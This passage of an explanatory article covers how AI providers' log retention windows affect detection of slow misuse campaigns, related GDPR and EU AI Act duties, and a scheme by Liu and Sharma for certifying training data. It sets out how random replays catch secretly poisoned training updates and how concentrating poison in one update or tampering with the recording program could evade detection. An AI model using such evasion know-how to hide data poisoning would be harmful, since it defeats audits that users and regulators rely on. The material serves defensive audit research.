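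The provider can remove the limit by keeping a summary after it deletes the text. For each suspicious request, it could store the date, the type of activity and a fingerprint of the target. In the evenly spaced example, the fourth entry would arrive on day 45 and raise the alarm. By then the provider would have deleted the text of the first two requests, so an investigator could read only the latest two.

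Such a summary needs little storage. If a service handled a billion requests a day (an invented figure) and recorded a 100-byte entry for one in a thousand, a year of entries would take 36.5 gigabytes. As with any bounded memory, the designer must choose in advance what to record. The alarm also works only if every step looks at least slightly suspicious. Customers may object that keeping a list of their suspicious requests counts as retaining data.

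Neither company has publicly justified its window with measurements. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic asked for data over a "meaningful period" without arguing that 30 days was the right one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* refers readers to a separate white paper on the threats Anthropic has in mind for the reasons behind the 30-day rule. Anthropic also did not say how long the rolling window in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lasts. Customers store the data under their own retention policies, according to The Stack, a technology news site, so the available history may vary by customer. OpenAI's announcement does not specify a window.

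A provider could use its past investigations to measure how retention length affects detection. For each known case, it would hide all records older than 7, 30 or 90 days and test whether its monitors still found the attack. Retention length would probably matter little for a campaign as intense as Alibaba's, but more for slow operations with few requests. However, the cases a provider knows about are mostly those that its existing window could catch, so the test would make short windows look better than they are. Keeping a small random sample for much longer would help correct this.

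### Legal duties to delete and to keep

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed retention period. Its storage limitation principle lets an organisation keep data that identify people only as long as it needs them for its stated purpose. A provider could more easily defend a 30-day window if it had measured how many attacks that window catches. A summary that contains an account name can still count as personal data, and the principle would then apply to it too. The Next Web describes retention by the provider as awkward to approve under the GDPR and under special rules for health and financial records.

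Other laws require companies to keep data. American law obliges OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it retains flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention. Courts can also demand records that a company has, including any logs kept for safety, but the company can't hand over text it has deleted. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that a lawsuit by the New York Times compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

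The EU's AI Act requires systems for uses it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. This is much longer than 30 days, but the logs need not contain every conversation in full. The rules were originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the original date may no longer hold.

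The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date in 2025. The summary describes the main sources in general terms, so an outsider cannot use it to check whether a particular document was in the training set or whether the developer left something out.

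### Checking training data without holding it

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose that the developer produce a certificate while the model trains, which outsiders can check later without repeating the training. A model learns in many small updates. Each one takes the current parameters, a batch of data, and some running figures from earlier updates, known as the optimizer state, and produces new parameters and a new state. The method works as follows:

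1. For every update, a program on the developer's machines records fingerprints of the parameters and the optimizer state before and after, and of the data batch.
2. The program adds the record to a signed chain. Each entry depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.
3. It selects some updates at random and runs them again, to check that the declared data and method really produce the recorded result.
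4. An outside verifier checks that each update begins where the last one ended and that the finished model matches the chain.

The chain gets longer as models grow, but the verifier can read it once, in order, using constant memory, so the final step is also a single-pass check.

Hashing billions of parameters at every update would be slow, so Liu and Sharma multiply the parameters by a few fixed lists of numbers and record a hash of the results. Suppose a model has three parameters, 2, 1 and 2, and the fixed list is 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 8/3. If the developer secretly changes the first parameter to 5, the result becomes 14/3 and the hash no longer matches. To hide the change, the developer must alter another parameter, such as by lowering the second to −2. With more lists, a hidden change has to alter more parameters. Liu and Sharma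 prove that it can't be confined to a few, which makes it easier for the random replays to detect.

### How often cheating would show

If *k* updates are false and the program replays each update with probability *p*, the chance of replaying at least one false update is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If an auditor replays 1% of updates, the chance of catching at least one false update is 10% when there are ten, 63% when there are 100 and 95% when there are 300. A developer who secretly added 250 poisoned documents, each in a different update, would have a 92% chance of being caught, but only a 1% chance if they were all in one update. Replaying more updates raises the chance but takes more computing.

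Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of updates checked, it almost always detected training data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. They spread the changes evenly over the training run, which makes detection easier according to the formula above. They also tried to alter a finished model's answers without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint revealed every altered version they reported.

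For the 2-billion-parameter model, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A 100-day training run would take up to 119 days, which is a long delay for a company racing its competitors. The *Deep Ignorance* filter, by comparison, took less than 1% of the computing for training. But the alternatives have larger drawbacks. An earlier system that proves every update mathematically needs up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters, and a faster statistical test does not reliably detect added data.

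How much an outsider can verify depends on what the developer discloses. An outsider who has both the training data and the model's weights can confirm exactly which data went into the model. One who has only the weights can still check that a particular text, such as a question from a public test, was not in the training set. The method cannot certify anything if the developer offers only paid access over the internet, as with most of the strongest models. Such a developer could perhaps show the weights to a trusted auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

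The certificate also doesn't show that the data are safe. If a stranger plants poisoned pages on the web and the developer unknowingly trains on them, the chain will correctly record this. An auditor who later learns what the pages contained could search the chain for their text, though the fingerprints presumably wouldn't match reworded copies.

The scheme depends on the program that writes the chain, which runs on machines the developer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it, though a large AI company has the skills and motive to try. They also describe a stronger version that relies on cryptographic proofs instead, but their practical system uses disguised code because it is faster. Hardware that attests to its own software, like the kind OpenAI is testing for customers' prompts, might protect the program better, but outsiders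 would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.
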